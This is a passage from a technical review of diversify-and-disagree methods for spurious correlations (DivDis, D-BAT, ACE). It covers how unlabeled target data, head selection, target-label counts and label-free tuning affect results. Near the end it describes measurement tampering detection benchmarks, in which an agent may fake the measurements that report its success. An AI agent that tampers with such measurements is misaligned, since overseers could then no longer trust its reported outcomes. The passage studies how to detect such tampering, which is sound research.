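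The best evidence that DivDis does not need a specially arranged unlabeled set comes from Camelyon17. Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's official unlabeled images, which came from a hospital outside the source data, and did not resample them by tumor or by any shortcut. DivDis scored 90.4% on the test set, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabeled data, with standard deviations just under two points. As noted earlier, there is no record of how they set the diversity weight.

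Pagliardini and colleagues used no target data in one small example. They made the unlabeled points by adversarial perturbation, which changes inputs slightly in the direction that most affects a model's answer. They did this only for points in a plane, so the example doesn't show that artificial inputs would be enough for photographs.

### Separate or combined group losses in ACE

ACE's user has to choose the form of the loss as well as the lower bound, and the form can matter. The default, the separate loss, requires disagreement in each direction, while the combined loss ranks both directions together. Daniels and colleagues used the separate loss on balanced datasets and the combined loss on imbalanced ones, and also tried the reverse for comparison.

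In Waterbirds-CC, 40% of the target images fall in one disagreement group and 10% in the other. With a lower bound of 0.5 and 64 unlabeled images per step, the separate loss pushes the heads to disagree on 16 images in each direction. The smaller group has only 6.4 images per step on average, so the loss also pushes the heads to disagree on images where the concepts agree. The combined loss uses the 32 most likely disagreements, regardless of direction. This matches the average number of disagreement images per step, 25.6 from the larger group and 6.4 from the smaller one.

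The combined loss has a weakness that matters on balanced data. In the cow and camel example, one head could answer "cow" only if both the animal and the background indicate a cow, and the other could answer "camel" only if both indicate a camel. Both heads are right on every source photograph. They disagree only when the animal and the background conflict, and then the first always answers "camel" and the second "cow". The combined loss can therefore be zero even though neither head classifies by the animal alone or the background alone. If the two kinds of conflict are equally common, each head is wrong on half of the conflicting photographs.

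The separate loss penalizes this pair heavily because it also requires photographs that the first head labels "cow" and the second labels "camel", and there are none. The weakness hardly matters on very imbalanced data. In CelebA-CC, for example, nearly all conflicts run in one direction, so a pair of heads that always disagrees in that direction is almost the same as the correct pair.

A developer who relied on the source data's class balance would therefore choose the wrong loss if the source classes were balanced but most target conflicts were in the same direction.

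### What domain expertise would have to include

People who use these methods on a real problem usually know something about it. A radiologist knows that drains follow treatment. Anyone who works with portraits could guess that dark-haired women are far more common than blond men, which is enough to choose ACE's combined loss for CelebA-CC. Such knowledge requires no target labels, and it would be unreasonable to forbid its use. Daniels and colleagues present it as an advantage of ACE that users can set the lower bound from domain knowledge.

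The expert's knowledge has to be rather specific, though. To choose the number of heads, the expert must know how many features predict the source labels, including shortcuts that nobody has noticed. To compose the unlabeled set or choose the group loss, the expert must know what the misleading feature is and roughly how often it conflicts with the label in each direction. In the X-ray case, that means knowing how common untreated pneumothorax and drains each are among the patients on whom the classifier will be used. Hospital records may contain such figures, but the figures come from diagnoses that doctors have already made, so they are summaries of target labels.

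Domain expertise is least useful for choosing the backbone. With DivDis, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scores 70.5%, while a ViT trained on the same labels scores 22.7%. An ornithologist could not predict this difference from knowledge of birds.

An expert who can name the misleading feature can also address it in other ways. The radiologist could look for X-rays of untreated patients to add to the labeled data, or annotate drains in the source images. A fair comparison would give an ordinary classifier the same information. Daniels and colleagues used such information when they trained D-BAT's first model on background labels.

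A developer who lacks this knowledge can buy part of it with a small number of labels. If an ordinary classifier has learned only the misleading feature, its error rate on the target data equals the mix rate. Labeling 50 randomly chosen target images estimates that rate with a standard error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071,$$

or 7.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a mix rate of 0.1 from one of 0.5, and so to choose between ACE's two lower bounds or between DivDis and D-BAT. The 50 labels would belong in the method's reported label count, along with any used to choose the head.

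## Choosing the final head

After training, the developer has two or more heads that fit the source labels and disagree on target data, but usually needs only one. When the spurious correlation is complete, nothing in the training data shows which head to use.

### Why the choice needs outside information

Suppose two developers have the same source photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, each labeled 0 or 1, and the same unlabeled target photographs. One wants to classify the animals and the other the backgrounds, but their source labels are identical because the two rules agree on every source photograph. If they run the same code with the same random seed, they get the same two heads. If one head follows the animal and the other follows the background, any selection rule that uses only these data and heads picks the same head for both developers, so it picks the wrong head for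 one of them.

Choosing at random doesn't help. If a rule picks the animal head with probability $p$, it is right for the first developer with probability $p$ and for the second with probability $1-p$, so for at least one of them it is right at most 50% of the time. With $N$ heads that each match a different developer's intention, the rule is right with probability at most $1/N$ for at least one of the $N$ developers.

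The argument also covers classifiers that combine the heads. On every target photograph where the animal and the background conflict, an answer of 0 or 1 is right for exactly one of the two developers. If the mix rate is $r$, the accuracies that the two developers get from the same classifier average at most

$$1 - \frac{r}{2},$$

which is 75% at a mix rate of 0.5. Any change that helps one developer on these photographs hurts the other equally.

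Some rules for choosing a head replace target labels with an assumption about the target, which may well be true but has to come from the developer. One rule is to take the head that differs most from an ordinary classifier. This would work on Waterbirds-CC or MNIST-CIFAR, because the misleading feature in these benchmarks is also the one that networks learn most easily, but it would fail whenever the easy feature is the intended one. Another rule is to take the head whose label frequencies are closest to those of the source data. This would find the bird head on Waterbirds-CC, for the same reason that DivDis's label prior favors it, but it would be wrong for someone who wanted to classify backgrounds.

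The source labels can settle the choice only if the correlation has exceptions, as it does in the original Waterbirds.

With two heads and a complete correlation, the missing information is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing a head can therefore require very little extra information, but no amount of source data can provide it.

### Sources of the missing information

Lee and colleagues write that choosing the final head in DivDis requires information beyond what the training step used, and they propose three ways to get it.

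*Active querying* asks for labels on the target inputs where the heads disagree most. For each unlabeled input $x$, the method adds up the distances between the heads' predictions,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and sends the $m$ inputs with the largest sums to a person for labeling. It then keeps the head with the highest accuracy on those inputs. The default is 16 labels for two heads. Lee and colleagues used that number for Waterbirds, the chest X-rays and the three benchmarks with complete correlations in real images or text, and a single label for MNIST-CIFAR and the points in a square.

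When two heads disagree on a two-class example, exactly one is right, so the label always favors one of them. On a three-class task such as MultiNLI-CC, both can be wrong, and then the label doesn't help choose between them. With more than two heads, each label on a two-class task can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so choosing among 20 heads takes at least five labels.

Active querying has two drawbacks that the number of labels doesn't reflect. The developer can only request the labels after training, and a new training run with other settings will usually produce a different list of inputs to label. The labeled inputs are also an unusual sample, because the method picks inputs on which the heads disagree. Accuracy on them helps to rank the heads but doesn't estimate how often the chosen head will be right in use.

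In *random querying*, the developer requests labels for a random subset of the target inputs. They can do this before training and reuse the labels for every run, and a head's accuracy on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on the target data. But a label only helps choose between the heads where they disagree, so if they disagree on a tenth of the inputs, about nine in ten labels don't help.

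The third approach needs no target labels. Grad-CAM marks the regions of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. Lee and colleagues applied it to a random MNIST-CIFAR source image on which the two heads gave the same answer. One head's heat map covered the digit and the other's covered the photograph of the vehicle. Someone who knows that the vehicle is the intended feature can choose the second head from this one image. The maps for six more source images were equally clear. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison for datasets with labeled object locations, such as COCO.

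The heat maps are consistent with the symmetry argument, because the person reading them knows which feature the labels are supposed to describe. The maps let that knowledge replace target labels, and it is often easier to get. A birdwatcher doesn't need to label any target images to see that a map covers the water instead of the bird.

The evidence for using heat maps to choose a head is thin. MNIST-CIFAR puts its two features in separate halves of the image, which suits a technique that shows locations. In the tank story that Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created, the misleading feature was the brightness of the whole picture, so a heat map may have no particular region to mark for a head that uses it. A head that uses an animal's color and a head that uses its shape could also both produce maps that cover the animal.

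Knowing the structure of a task can also show which head to choose. In measurement tampering detection, the agent never tampers after a good outcome, so wherever the two concepts differ, the true outcome is bad. Daniels and colleagues trained their two heads to disagree only in this direction, with one head answering "bad" and the other "good", so they knew from the start which head was the outcome classifier. They evaluated ACE on two datasets with a balanced test set of real and faked successes. Its AUC was within one point of the best method's on the first dataset. On the second, it beat both baselines but not the best method. This way of choosing the head needs no labels because the asymmetry follows from the definition of tampering, but few tasks have such an asymmetry.

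### How many labels the choice takes

Lee and colleagues tested active and random querying on MNIST-CIFAR. One actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying needed about 32.

They also give a bound for random labels. Suppose the $N$ heads have error rates $l_1 \leq l_2 \leq \dots \leq l_N$ on the target data, and let $\Delta = l_2 - l_1$ be the gap between the best and the second best. The best head then comes out on top with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of random labels is

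$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of $m$ random draws is far from its true value. The chance that one head's measured error is off by more than $\Delta/2$ is at most $2\exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$. If no head's error is off by that much, the best head also has the lowest measured error. The chance that at least one of the $N$ heads is off by that much is at most $2N\exp(-m\Delta^2/2)$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the formula.

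For two heads whose accuracies differ by 30 points, and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly,

$$m = \frac{2(\log 4 - \log 0.05)}{0.3^2} \approx \frac{8.76}{0.09} \approx 98.$$

Lee and colleagues call $m$ the required number of labels, but the proof shows only that $m$ labels are enough. Fewer will usually do, because the bound does not account for both heads being tested on the same inputs. Suppose the two heads disagree on half of the target inputs. For a gap of 30 points, the better head must then win 80% of the disagreements. A normal approximation to the difference in their scores gives about 13 randomly sampled labels for a 5% risk.

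The bound is also loose on MNIST-CIFAR. DivDis reached a little over 75% accuracy there, and a head that relies on the digit is right half of the time, so the gap is about 25 points and the bound gives 141 labels. Lee and colleagues found that 32 were enough, and the normal approximation gives about 19.

The calculation is simpler for active labels, since each label is a vote for one of the heads. The table shows the percentage of the time that a majority vote selects the better head, assuming the votes are independent and a coin toss settles ties.

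| Disagreements won by the better head | 1 label | 5 labels | 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 99 | over 99.9 |
| 75% | 75 | 90 | 98 |
| 60% | 60 | 68 | 79 |

The default of 16 labels is enough unless the two heads are nearly equally good, in which case a wrong choice lowers accuracy only slightly. A single label works better on MNIST-CIFAR than the table predicts. When the heads' accuracies differ by 25 points and they disagree on half of the inputs, the better head is right on only about 75% of the disagreements, so one label on a random disagreement would mislead the developer about a quarter of the time. The vehicle head is probably more reliable on the images where the heads disagree most strongly, which active querying selects.

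This extra reliability is an advantage of active querying, but it could become a weakness. Heads can learn to disagree because of features unrelated to either concept, as Daniels and colleagues warn for ACE. If such features cause the strongest disagreements, labels on the inputs where the heads disagree most are weak evidence of which head is better on ordinary inputs.

### Labels for head choice against labels for tuning

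The bound also applies when a developer uses the same target labels to choose the settings. Lee and colleagues' hyperparameter grid on Waterbirds has 16 combinations of weights, and each produces two heads, so there are 32 candidates. With $N = 32$ and the other numbers unchanged,

$$m = \frac{2(\log 64 - \log 0.05)}{0.3^2} \approx 159.$$

Going from 2 candidates to 32 takes only 61 more random labels, because $N$ appears inside a logarithm and the same labels can score every candidate. With active labels, the total can reach 256 if each of the 16 runs needs its own 16. These labels show which of a run's two heads is better, but they don't allow a fair comparison between runs, because each run's labeled images come from its own list of disagreements.

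The 159 random labels may not identify the best of the 32 candidates, because several good heads from neighboring settings will probably have almost the same accuracy, with gaps far smaller than 30 points. The proof still shows that if every measured error is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, the chosen head is at most $\Delta$ worse than the best candidate. A developer can therefore use 159 labels to rule out heads that are more than 30 points worse than the best one, which is roughly the difference between a bird classifier and a background classifier. To get within 5 points of the best, the bound requires 5,724 labels. The true number is probably much smaller, but distinguishing heads with smaller differences does take more labels.

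The labeled sets that researchers used for tuning have far more than the 16 labels DivDis uses to choose a head. Pagliardini and colleagues tuned D-BAT with the standard Waterbirds validation set, which has 1,199 images (about 75 times as many), and the Camelyon17 validation set from the extra hospital, which has 34,904. By the bound, 1,199 labels are enough to choose a head within about 11 points of the best of 32 candidates.

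Counting only the labels used to choose a head can miss most of the total. For example, researchers who tuned a disagreement-based method on the full Waterbirds validation set and then reported only the 16 labels used to choose a head would omit 1,199 others, though a random sample of 159 might have been enough to tell the working settings from the failing ones.

### Comparison with training on the same labels

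A developer who has a few target labels can also train on them. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with two ways of doing this on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, using 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 labeled target examples. The first is plain training on the source data plus the labeled examples, which all come from the minority groups, where the label and the spurious feature conflict. The second is *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which trains a network normally on the source data and then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from every group.

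DFR made much better use of the labels than plain training did. DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy than either method with the same number of labels, even with random querying. Lee and colleagues report that DivDis with 4 labels beat both of the other methods with 128.

The result is plausible because DivDis only has to pick one of two finished classifiers. DFR has to fit all the weights of a new last layer, and with four labels it has one example per group. Plain training has at most 128 images that contradict the background rule, under 3% of the total, against 4,555 source images that support it. The original Waterbirds has 240 such contradicting images, and Daniels and colleagues still got only 51.1% on the worst group with plain training. DivDis reached 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC with 16 labels.

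Lee and colleagues checked whether the labels alone explain DivDis's gain. They trained two models independently on Waterbirds-CC, without any disagreement term, and compared their ensemble with the better of the two, chosen using target labels. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% for the ensemble and 36.0% for the chosen model. Choosing a head with labels therefore helps very little when neither head has learned to recognize the bird. Benoit and colleagues make the same point in general terms and treat the training of the heads as the critical stage. The Waterbirds-CC result is the best argument against the suspicion that DivDis gets its advantage from the 16 labels.

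The comparison favors the other methods in two ways. Finding minority examples or balancing the groups requires knowing each labeled image's background as well as its bird type, whereas DivDis needs only the bird labels. The examples given to plain training also all conflict with the background rule, while many of DivDis's randomly chosen labels are uninformative.

The comparison favors DivDis in other ways. DivDis trains on the entire target validation set without labels, and neither of the other methods uses these unlabeled images. Lee and colleagues could have compared it with a method that uses both the unlabeled images and the same few labels, such as pseudo-labeling with the labeled examples included. There is also no record of how they chose the diversity weight for these tasks. If they used labeled target images to choose it, DivDis used more than 4 labels at the first point of the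 comparison.

The range of 4 to 128 labels also matters. DivDis uses labels only to choose a head, so once it has found the better one, more labels can't improve it. Lee and colleagues note that the final accuracy is the same for all three ways of choosing, as long as each selects the best head. DFR continues to improve with more labels, so it may overtake DivDis beyond 128. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 labels. If the researchers used it for tuning, the fair comparison would be with DFR trained on all of those labels, which the experiment doesn't include.

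### How the other methods choose a head

Pagliardini and colleagues write that a user can average the D-BAT models or, given some labeled data from the downstream task, select one of them. In their experiments, they trained two models and reported the one with the higher validation accuracy. Only the appendix specifies which distribution the validation data come from. For the three natural datasets, they used the same validation sets to tune the diversity weight, so choosing between the two models required no additional labels. The choice is still oracle selection on Waterbirds and Office-Home, and on Camelyon17 it relies on labels from a third hospital. For the three synthetic datasets, the misleading feature is random in the validation data, as in the test data, so the choice is oracle selection there too.

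The synthetic results give a rough idea of how much accuracy the choice can add. D-BAT's selected model scored 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR, 94.8% on a version with clothing in place of vehicles, and 90.2% on a version of Colored MNIST with ten digits whose color predicts the label perfectly. An ordinary model scored 50.0%, 52.9% and 12.3% on the same tasks. D-BAT's first model is an ordinary model, so choosing between the two at random would average about 62%, 74% and 51%. The gap between these averages and the selected model's scores is a real gain from selection, but it depends on labels.

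On these tasks the developer could also have chosen the second model without looking at any labels, because the task designers made the feature the first model learned misleading. That choice would be wrong on any task where ordinary training had already found the intended feature.

Daniels and colleagues used the test labels to decide which head to score on which concept. They trained two heads and scored them on two concepts, such as the bird and the background, so there were two ways to match heads with concepts. With two perfect heads and a mix rate of 0.5, the right match gives 100% accuracy on both concepts and the wrong match gives 50% on both.

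This use of an oracle fits what Daniels and colleagues set out to measure, since they count a method as successful if it finds both concepts, even if nobody knows yet which head is which. The scores are therefore evidence about training, but they don't show how well a developer would do after choosing a head with a few labels, which they recommend but did not test on these benchmarks. The calculations above suggest that a few labels are enough to choose between two well-separated heads, so not testing this probably matters little when ACE works well. When its heads are blends of both concepts, a developer would need more labels, and the better head would still be a blend.

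### The reply that earlier methods also used target labels

Lee and colleagues anticipate the objection that DivDis uses target labels. Part of their answer is that LfF and JTT also used labeled target data for tuning, as mentioned earlier. The abstract of their 2023 conference version gives a small number of target labels as an example of the extra information the second stage needs, and their conclusion lists a few labels among the method's drawbacks, so one could add in their defense that this supervision is not hidden.

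They are right on the second point, at least for head choice. They state how many labels the method uses, how it picks the inputs and how it uses the answers, so a reader can estimate the labeling cost and repeat the procedure. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz asked for this when they wrote that an algorithm is incomplete without a selection method. Daniels and colleagues criticize the earlier methods for using target labels in tuning and early stopping, but they recommend using a few to choose a head, so the two groups don't disagree here.

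The comparison with LfF and JTT is a weaker defense, because it doesn't show whether DivDis works with only 16 target labels. The reply also applies only to the labels that the DivDis paper reports. Sixteen is an accurate count for a developer who already has a suitable diversity weight, label prior, stopping time and backbone, but for anyone else it covers only the last step, choosing the head.

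How much the declared labels matter in practice also depends on how hard they are to provide. In the bird benchmark, anyone with a field guide can label 16 photographs in a few minutes. A radiologist can probably do the same for 16 chest X-rays. In measurement tampering, however, the heads disagree on inputs where the measurements indicate success but the job may have gone badly. To label one of these, someone has to find out what happened without relying on the measurements, which is the work the classifier is meant to avoid. Active querying requires few labels, but they are for the most ambiguous inputs, which may also be the hardest to label. A developer should therefore count the labeling effort as well as the number of labels.

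### Averaging the heads

A developer can avoid choosing a head by using all the heads together. Pagliardini and colleagues average the class probabilities from D-BAT's two models. The table shows the percent accuracy on the test data of this average and of the better single model, for both D-BAT and ordinary training. On Camelyon17 and Office-Home, the researchers ran D-BAT once with unlabeled inputs from the test distribution and once with inputs from another hospital or visual style.

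| Dataset and unlabeled inputs | Ordinary, single | D-BAT, better model | Ordinary, average | D-BAT, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, target | 86.0 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| Camelyon17, test hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 80.9 | 91.9 |
| Camelyon17, other hospital | 80.3 | 88.8 | 80.9 | 85.9 |
| Office-Home, target style | 50.4 | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Office-Home, other style | 51.7 | 51.7 | 53.9 | 54.5 |

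On Waterbirds and on Camelyon17 with images from the test hospital, averaging scored 1.2 points lower than choosing the better model, and it kept most of D-BAT's lead over ordinary training. On Camelyon17 with images from another hospital, it scored 2.9 points lower. On Office-Home, averaging was better than choosing, but ordinary training gained about as much from averaging, so most of the improvement comes from combining any two models. Pagliardini and colleagues also report that D-BAT's lead over ordinary ensembles on Waterbirds and Office-Home persists in ensembles of up to five models.

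They give no averages for the three synthetic datasets. They say that an ordinary model learns nothing that carries over to the test data when the correlation is complete, so they saw no point in including one in an ensemble. That leaves out the case where head choice matters most, but we can use the symmetry argument to predict the result. Suppose the animal head gives a cow on sand a probability of 0.90 of being a cow, and the background head gives it 0.05. The average is 0.475, so the ensemble answers "camel". If the background head had given 0.15 instead, the average would have been 0.525 and the answer "cow". The ensemble follows the more confident head, which is often the one that uses the simple feature. If one developer wants animals and another wants backgrounds, the ensemble can't do better on average across the two than a random choice of head.

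Averaging works on Waterbirds and Camelyon17 because their source data favor the intended feature to some extent and the two models agree on most inputs. But the ensemble results depend on the same labels as the single-model results, because Pagliardini and colleagues tuned D-BAT's diversity weight on labeled validation data before computing the averages.

### Flagging the inputs on which the heads disagree

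The developer can also keep the heads separate and have the system answer only when they agree, passing other inputs to a person. This works without identifying which head is right. Daniels and colleagues mention a version of this approach, using the whole ensemble for better uncertainty estimates, as the alternative to selecting a head with target labels.

Averaging two models' predictions can show where they disagree. If one model gives an image a 95% probability of being a cow and the other gives it 5%, the average is 50%, so the ensemble is maximally uncertain even though each model is confident. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with ensembles of two models trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the other eight digits as the unlabeled set. They blended a zero and a one pixel by pixel, and extended the blend past both ends so that the images no longer looked like either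 digit. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, while D-BAT's ensembles were also uncertain about images far from it. All the ensembles had a test accuracy of about 99%, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them.

In a second test, they trained ensembles of four models on five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories, used the other five as the unlabeled set, and measured the models' confidence on images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different categories. Ordinary ensembles often gave their predicted class a probability above 90%, as did MC-Dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network. D-BAT usually gave its predicted class a probability below 70%. Its accuracy on the five training categories was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the ordinary ensemble and 90.4% for MC-Dropout.

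These experiments used no target labels to choose a head and no inputs from the test distribution. But they test whether the ensemble detects unfamiliar images, which is easier than detecting ambiguous ones. A photograph of a cow on sand, for example, clearly shows a familiar animal on a familiar background. The ensemble can flag it only if one head has learned the animal and another the background, so flagging depends on the same settings as head choice. The ensemble will miss it if the diversity weight is too low, so that both heads rely on the background, or if both heads rely on a misleading third feature.

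The settings also determine how many inputs the system flags for review. On CelebA-CC with a mix rate of 0.1, DivDis heads that reached their lowest penalty would flag about four times as many images as necessary, while D-BAT models that reached their lowest penalty would flag every image.

The developer must then choose a disagreement threshold, because the heads give probabilities and rarely agree or disagree completely. A low threshold sends more inputs to the reviewer, while a high one lets more mistakes through. The developer can measure the reviewer's workload at each threshold with unlabeled target data, but needs labels on unflagged inputs to measure the mistakes. If a developer labels 60 random unflagged inputs and finds no error, the error rate among unflagged inputs is below 5% with about 95% confidence. Those 60 labels are nearly four times DivDis's default budget for choosing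 a head.

Flagging inputs for review also tends to become a way of choosing a head. Each time a reviewer labels a flagged photograph as a cow or a camel, they provide a target label on an input where the heads disagree, just as in active querying. If one head is right on 90% of these inputs, about five labels are usually enough to identify it. Flagging still makes sense after that if the target data may change again, or if the better head's remaining errors are serious enough to justify the reviewer's time.

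## Selecting settings without target labels

Two developers can have exactly the same data but want different concepts, so no label-free rule can pick the right head for both. A label-free rule for choosing settings can still be right for both, because it can score the whole set of heads that a training run produces. Suppose again that one developer wants to classify animals and the other backgrounds. A run that produces one animal head and one background head suits both, since each can take the head they need.

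### Recovering both concepts

Tuning without target labels is possible in principle, but it requires assumptions about the target data. A flexible network can fit the source labels and still assign any labels to the conflicting photographs, and 100 such photographs can be labeled in 2^100 ways.

ACE is a self-training method, so the network learns partly from its own predictions. Daniels and colleagues write that popular methods of this kind rely on the *cluster assumption*, which holds that data form clusters, the members of a cluster share a class, and regions with little data lie between the classes. They adapted the points-in-a-square task to resemble this by placing a tight clump of points in the middle of each quarter of the square. Lee and colleagues had spread the points evenly over each quarter.

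In the cow and camel example, the target photographs form four clusters, and the source labels determine the labels of two of them. If a head must give every photograph in a cluster the same label, only four heads are consistent with the source labels.

| Head | Cows on sand | Camels on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the animal | cow | camel |
| Follows the background | camel | cow |
| "Cow" if either feature suggests a cow | cow | cow |
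| "Cow" only if both features do | camel | camel |

These four heads make six pairs, and only the animal head and the background head disagree in both directions, as ACE's separate loss requires. The unlabeled photographs are enough to find that pair.

Real photographs vary in more than two ways, however. If half of each cluster was taken in summer and half in winter, in the source data too, there are four conflicting clusters, and three pairs of heads satisfy the separate loss perfectly at a bound of 0.5. The first pair is still the animal head and the background head. In the second, one head classifies by the animal in summer and by the background in winter, and the other does the reverse. In the third, one head labels every conflicting photograph a cow in summer and a camel in winter, and the other assigns the opposite labels.

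Training will find the intended pair only if the network learns rules that ignore the season more easily than rules that use it. This is often plausible, but it depends on the network, and unlabeled data can't confirm it.

### Total validation loss

If the training loss favors the right set of heads, a developer can also use it to compare settings. Daniels and colleagues do this with total validation loss. For ACE the procedure is:

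1. Hold out some labeled source examples and some unlabeled target inputs.
2. Fix the lower bound on the mix rate.
3. Train a model for each combination of the other settings and save checkpoints.
4. For each checkpoint, add the held-out source loss to the held-out disagreement loss, with a weight of 1 on the disagreement loss whatever weight the training used.
5. Keep the checkpoint with the lowest total.

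The fixed weight in step 4 matters because scoring each run with its own training weight can favor a run trained without the disagreement loss. Suppose three runs are trained with weights of 0, 1 and 8 on that loss, and have held-out source losses of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 and held-out disagreement losses of 2.00, 0.25 and 0.10. With a fixed weight of 1, the totals are 2.01, 0.28 and 0.20, and the third run is selected. With each run's own training weight, the totals would be 0.01, 0.28 and 0.90, and the first run would be selected.

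The bound has to stay fixed for a similar reason. ACE raises it from zero during training, so a score that used the first epoch's bound would test the heads on hardly any images.

A weight of 1 is a natural choice for ACE because its disagreement loss is an ordinary classification loss on selected target images, using labels supplied by the heads. If those labels are right, both loss terms measure classification error in the same units. Daniels and colleagues tuned the learning rate, optimizer, weight decay and diversity weight this way, and only the diversity weight varied much between datasets.

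They then checked the rule against test labels on five datasets, with three random seeds each. They measured accuracy on both concepts, which fits a rule meant to find the set. For ACE, they describe the correlation between total validation loss and test accuracy as almost perfect. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate, and was good when the mix rate matched the one the method's loss assumes.

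Selecting D-BAT's settings by total validation loss can favor the wrong pair of models. Suppose the mix rate is 0.5 and the two models in a correct pair are each 99% sure of their answers. Their D-BAT penalty is about 3.92 on the target images where the concepts agree, and about 1.97 averaged over all target images. A pair that disagrees on every target image with the same confidence has a penalty of about 0.02. If that pair can tell target images from source images, it can also fit the source labels, and its total validation loss will be much lower.

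In their main experiments, Daniels and colleagues chose D-BAT's weights by total validation loss but its checkpoints by source loss. A failure on the original Waterbirds made them switch to source accuracy there, and they suspect that overfitting to the disagreement loss caused it. A developer with only unlabeled data would not see this failure in the scores and would have to predict it from the formula and some idea of the mix rate.

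The near-perfect correlation for ACE is encouraging, but a correlation over many models doesn't show that the top-scoring model is good. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) illustrates this with two invented sets of scores. Both have a Spearman rank correlation of 91.6 with accuracy, on a scale where 100 means an identical ranking, but in one set many of the highest scores belong to poor models. A correlation that gives more weight to the top of the ranking is 67.0 for that set and 93.9 for the other. On one real task, a score based on prediction entropy had a correlation of 84.5 but a weighted correlation of 24.7, because models with accuracies from 40% to 70% all scored about the same. Daniels and colleagues do not report how far the model with the lowest loss fell short of the best one in their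 search, which a developer would want to know.

The held-out disagreement loss can also be low when the heads disagree in a meaningless way, because ACE applies it only to the images on which they already seem most likely to disagree. For example, if two heads fit the source labels but answered at random, with full confidence, on target images, about 16 images in a batch of 64 would get each of the two opposite pairs of answers. A bound of 0.5 requires exactly that, so the loss would be close to zero. Total validation loss can therefore be used to detect heads that have not separated or that fit the source labels badly, but not heads whose disagreement is meaningless. The correlation that Daniels and colleagues found suggests that such disagreement was uncommon on their benchmarks, where one intended and one misleading feature were both easy for the network to learn.

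### Estimating the mix rate from validation loss

Total validation loss can set the diversity weight once the bound is fixed, but the bound still has to be chosen. On the original Waterbirds, where half of the test images break the link between bird and background, ACE had a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with a bound of 0.5 and 53.9% with a bound of 0.1, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training. Both ACE runs used the same label-free tuning to set the diversity weight, so almost all of ACE's advantage depended on the bound.

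Daniels and colleagues propose inferring the bound from the unlabeled data. Validation losses are usually hard to compare when a setting changes what the loss measures. But ACE averages its loss over the selected images in each disagreement group, so the loss should stay about the same as the bound rises, then start to increase once the bound passes the true mix rate.

The size of the rise is easy to work out for an ideal pair. If the true mix rate is $r$ and the bound is $\bar r > r$, a fraction $(\bar r - r)/\bar r$ of the selected images are ones on which the concepts agree. One head is wrong by ACE's standard on each of these. If that head is 99% confident, it pays $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$, so the average loss is about

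$$4.6 \times \frac{\bar r - r}{\bar r}.$$

With a true mix rate of 0.25, the loss is near zero up to a bound of 0.25, then rises to about 0.8 at 0.3 and 2.3 at 0.5. Heads trained with too high a bound will partly learn to disagree on the extra images, which makes the loss rise less steeply.

The developer trains ACE over a grid of bounds, varying both the total and the share of the smaller disagreement group, smooths the validation losses into a surface, and picks the highest bound before the loss rises substantially. Daniels and colleagues tried this on four image datasets. They found that the loss was a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two synthetic datasets and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

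The rule still needs a definition of "substantial". Daniels and colleagues take the highest bound within the 20th percentile of the validation loss surface, and they say they chose this threshold ad hoc, using oracle information about the mix rate and the test performance. The exact rule is also unclear, because their discussion of limitations calls it 20% of the *range* of the validation loss. The two readings can lead to very different bounds.

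Suppose the true mix rate is 0.5 and the developer tries ten bounds from 0.1 to 1. The losses rise slowly from 0.05 to 0.08 as the bound increases to 0.5, then jump to 0.77 and climb to 2.30. A cutoff 20 percent of the way up the range of losses allows any loss up to 0.50, so the rule correctly picks 0.5. A cutoff at the 20th percentile allows only the two lowest losses, so the rule picks 0.2. A percentile allows about the same share of the bounds whatever the true mix rate is, so the range seems the more sensible reading.

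In either version, the threshold was chosen and tested on the same four datasets. Choosing it used target labels, although the weights in ACE's main results were set without them. A fair test would fix the threshold and then evaluate it on datasets not used to choose it, as *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* did with its selection rule.

The estimate also requires a separate training run for each bound on the grid, and Daniels and colleagues list the number of trials as a drawback. For many tasks, labeling the 50 target images discussed earlier would cost less. Daniels and colleagues suggest that future methods could identify conflicting inputs during training by using the model's uncertainty or techniques that detect unfamiliar inputs. Such techniques would have to ignore images that merely look different, such as a cow on grass photographed with a new camera.

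A developer who has to guess the bound can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by raising the bound gradually. Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with and without a gradual increase. The increase helped substantially with a bound of 0.5 at low mix rates, where that bound is too high, but made only a modest difference with a bound of 0.1.

### The measurement tampering test

Measurement tampering detection comes closest to a realistic test of this kind of tuning. Daniels and colleagues used two tasks, Diamond in a Vault and Generated Stories, from an existing benchmark. They trained ACE and DivDis on labeled trusted examples, whose measurements are accurate, and on untrusted examples, where an agent may have tampered with the measurements. The untrusted examples came without labels or measurements.

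The researchers chose the learning rate and the diversity weight by total validation loss and kept the benchmark's default values for most other settings. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model for the first task and a one-billion-parameter model for the second, and averaged the results over eight random seeds.

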